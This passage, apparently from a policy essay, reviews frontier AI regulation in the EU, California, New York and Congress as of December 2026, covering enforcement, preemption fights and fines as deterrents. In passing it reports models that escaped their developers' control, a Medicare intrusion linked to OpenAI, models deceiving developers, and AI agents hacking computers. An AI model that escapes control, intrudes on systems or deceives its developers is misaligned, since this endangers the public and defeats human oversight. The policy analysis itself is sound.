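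By early December the Commission had not fined either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. Even if the replies describe better safeguards, it will be hard to tell how much the EU contributed, because American officials were also pressing both companies.

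The Commission may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 outside experts advises them, and held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, campaigners and researchers complained that the act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

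### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a bill stricter than a reporting law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

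State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, returned the next year with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let it block a release.

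SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day limit is shorter than the 29 or more days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion after discovering it. However, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurt nobody might fit neither category.

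New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way before it became final. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

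Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A bill in Congress would turn the frontier laws of all three states into federal law, according to its sponsor's office (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Another Californian proposal was SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. In its original form, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and a certified developer would have had a stronger defence if someone later sued over an injury. This would have replaced some of the law that acts after harm with law that acts before it. Society would lose little from weaker lawsuits over a catastrophe that no company could pay for, but it would lose more if lawsuits over smaller harms were weakened too.

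### Attempts to override the states

While states were passing these laws, opponents in Washington sought federal preemption. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order. He directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

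An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure from Washington may have influenced Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

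In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national AI standard that would impose few burdens. It proposed letting states keep enforcing general laws, such as those protecting children and consumers, and opposed creating a federal agency to write AI rules (Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects if companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It does not measure what companies have spent complying with state laws.

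The group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable for laws that cover every business using AI, but it applies much less to the main duties in SB 53, which cover only companies with revenue above $500 million.

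### The White House accord

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord could reduce risk if the auditors find problems and the companies fix them. But a company that ignores its auditors breaks no law, and competition gives it a reason to ignore them when a fix would delay a product. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it.

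### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to put such duties into federal law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and let independent organizations review their work.

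The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover models still being tested, over which the EU's authority is in doubt. But the secretary would need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and might not get it in time. Officials could also misuse such a power, which is why Winter and Bullock left broad emergency powers out of "radical optionality".

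Most of the dispute has been about federal preemption. A draft that the sponsors released in June would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. The draft's auditing and transparency duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The bill introduced in July would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

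Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, argued that fifty different state laws would make the country fall behind China. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, said any attempt to keep the states from acting was unacceptable (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at a December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

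Fiefia's division makes sense for catastrophes, since a rogue AI system in one state could harm people in every state. But if Congress overrides the states and then passes only weak rules, the states can't add stronger ones. On 19 November, Trahan proposed avoiding this by making the federal law a minimum and letting states keep stricter rules. The industry would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which rules count as stricter.

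### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

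These results show public concern, but not which law the public wants. The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, so some voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast might favour licensing, a ban or larger damages.

The new majority has not agreed on a law either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence, and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Other bills are reactive, including one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into computers.

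*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so they would need many Republican votes.

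### Fines before any harm

Fines can deter a company where damages cannot, because a government can collect them before a catastrophe, while the company still has money. Suppose the $10 billion firm's safety plan includes the $100 million precaution, but the firm considers skipping it for a year. Taking the precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $5 million, so the firm would gain $95 million by skipping it.

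California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would not change the firm's decision. The federal draft of June 2026 proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year. Under that draft, the firm would take the precaution if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above about 26 per cent. The EU can fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide sales, whichever is higher. If the firm's sales were $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million, and the firm would take the precaution if it thought the chance of paying that much was above about 63 per cent.

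These figures assume the firm has to take the precaution. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own plans, so a firm can avoid this kind of fine by leaving an expensive precaution out of its plan. EU officials have more control because they can decide that a company has not reduced a risk enough.

### How far these laws are pre-emptive

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Can officials stop a model before harm? |
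|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, but their power over unreleased models is disputed |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mostly postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, makers must show compliance before sale |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | No |
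| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |

All the laws in the table are pre-emptive, but the American ones already passed put far weaker conditions on frontier developers than New Mexico puts on coal mines. A mine there needs a permit and a certified blaster, whereas a developer in California needs a plan that it writes itself. One reason is that regulators of blasting could rely on research, while nobody has a comparable measure of how capable an AI model can safely be. Plans and incident reports may help officials develop one, but they will not stop a developer from going ahead after accurately describing a danger.

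A few months of enforcement cannot show whether these laws prevent disasters. Even if AI had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the EU's rules halved that chance, the probability of avoiding one in the first four months would rise only from about 99 to 99.5 per cent. Researchers could learn sooner whether outside testers find dangers that companies had missed, and whether companies report incidents faster than the 83 days it took for news of the Medicare intrusion to reach the Australian government.
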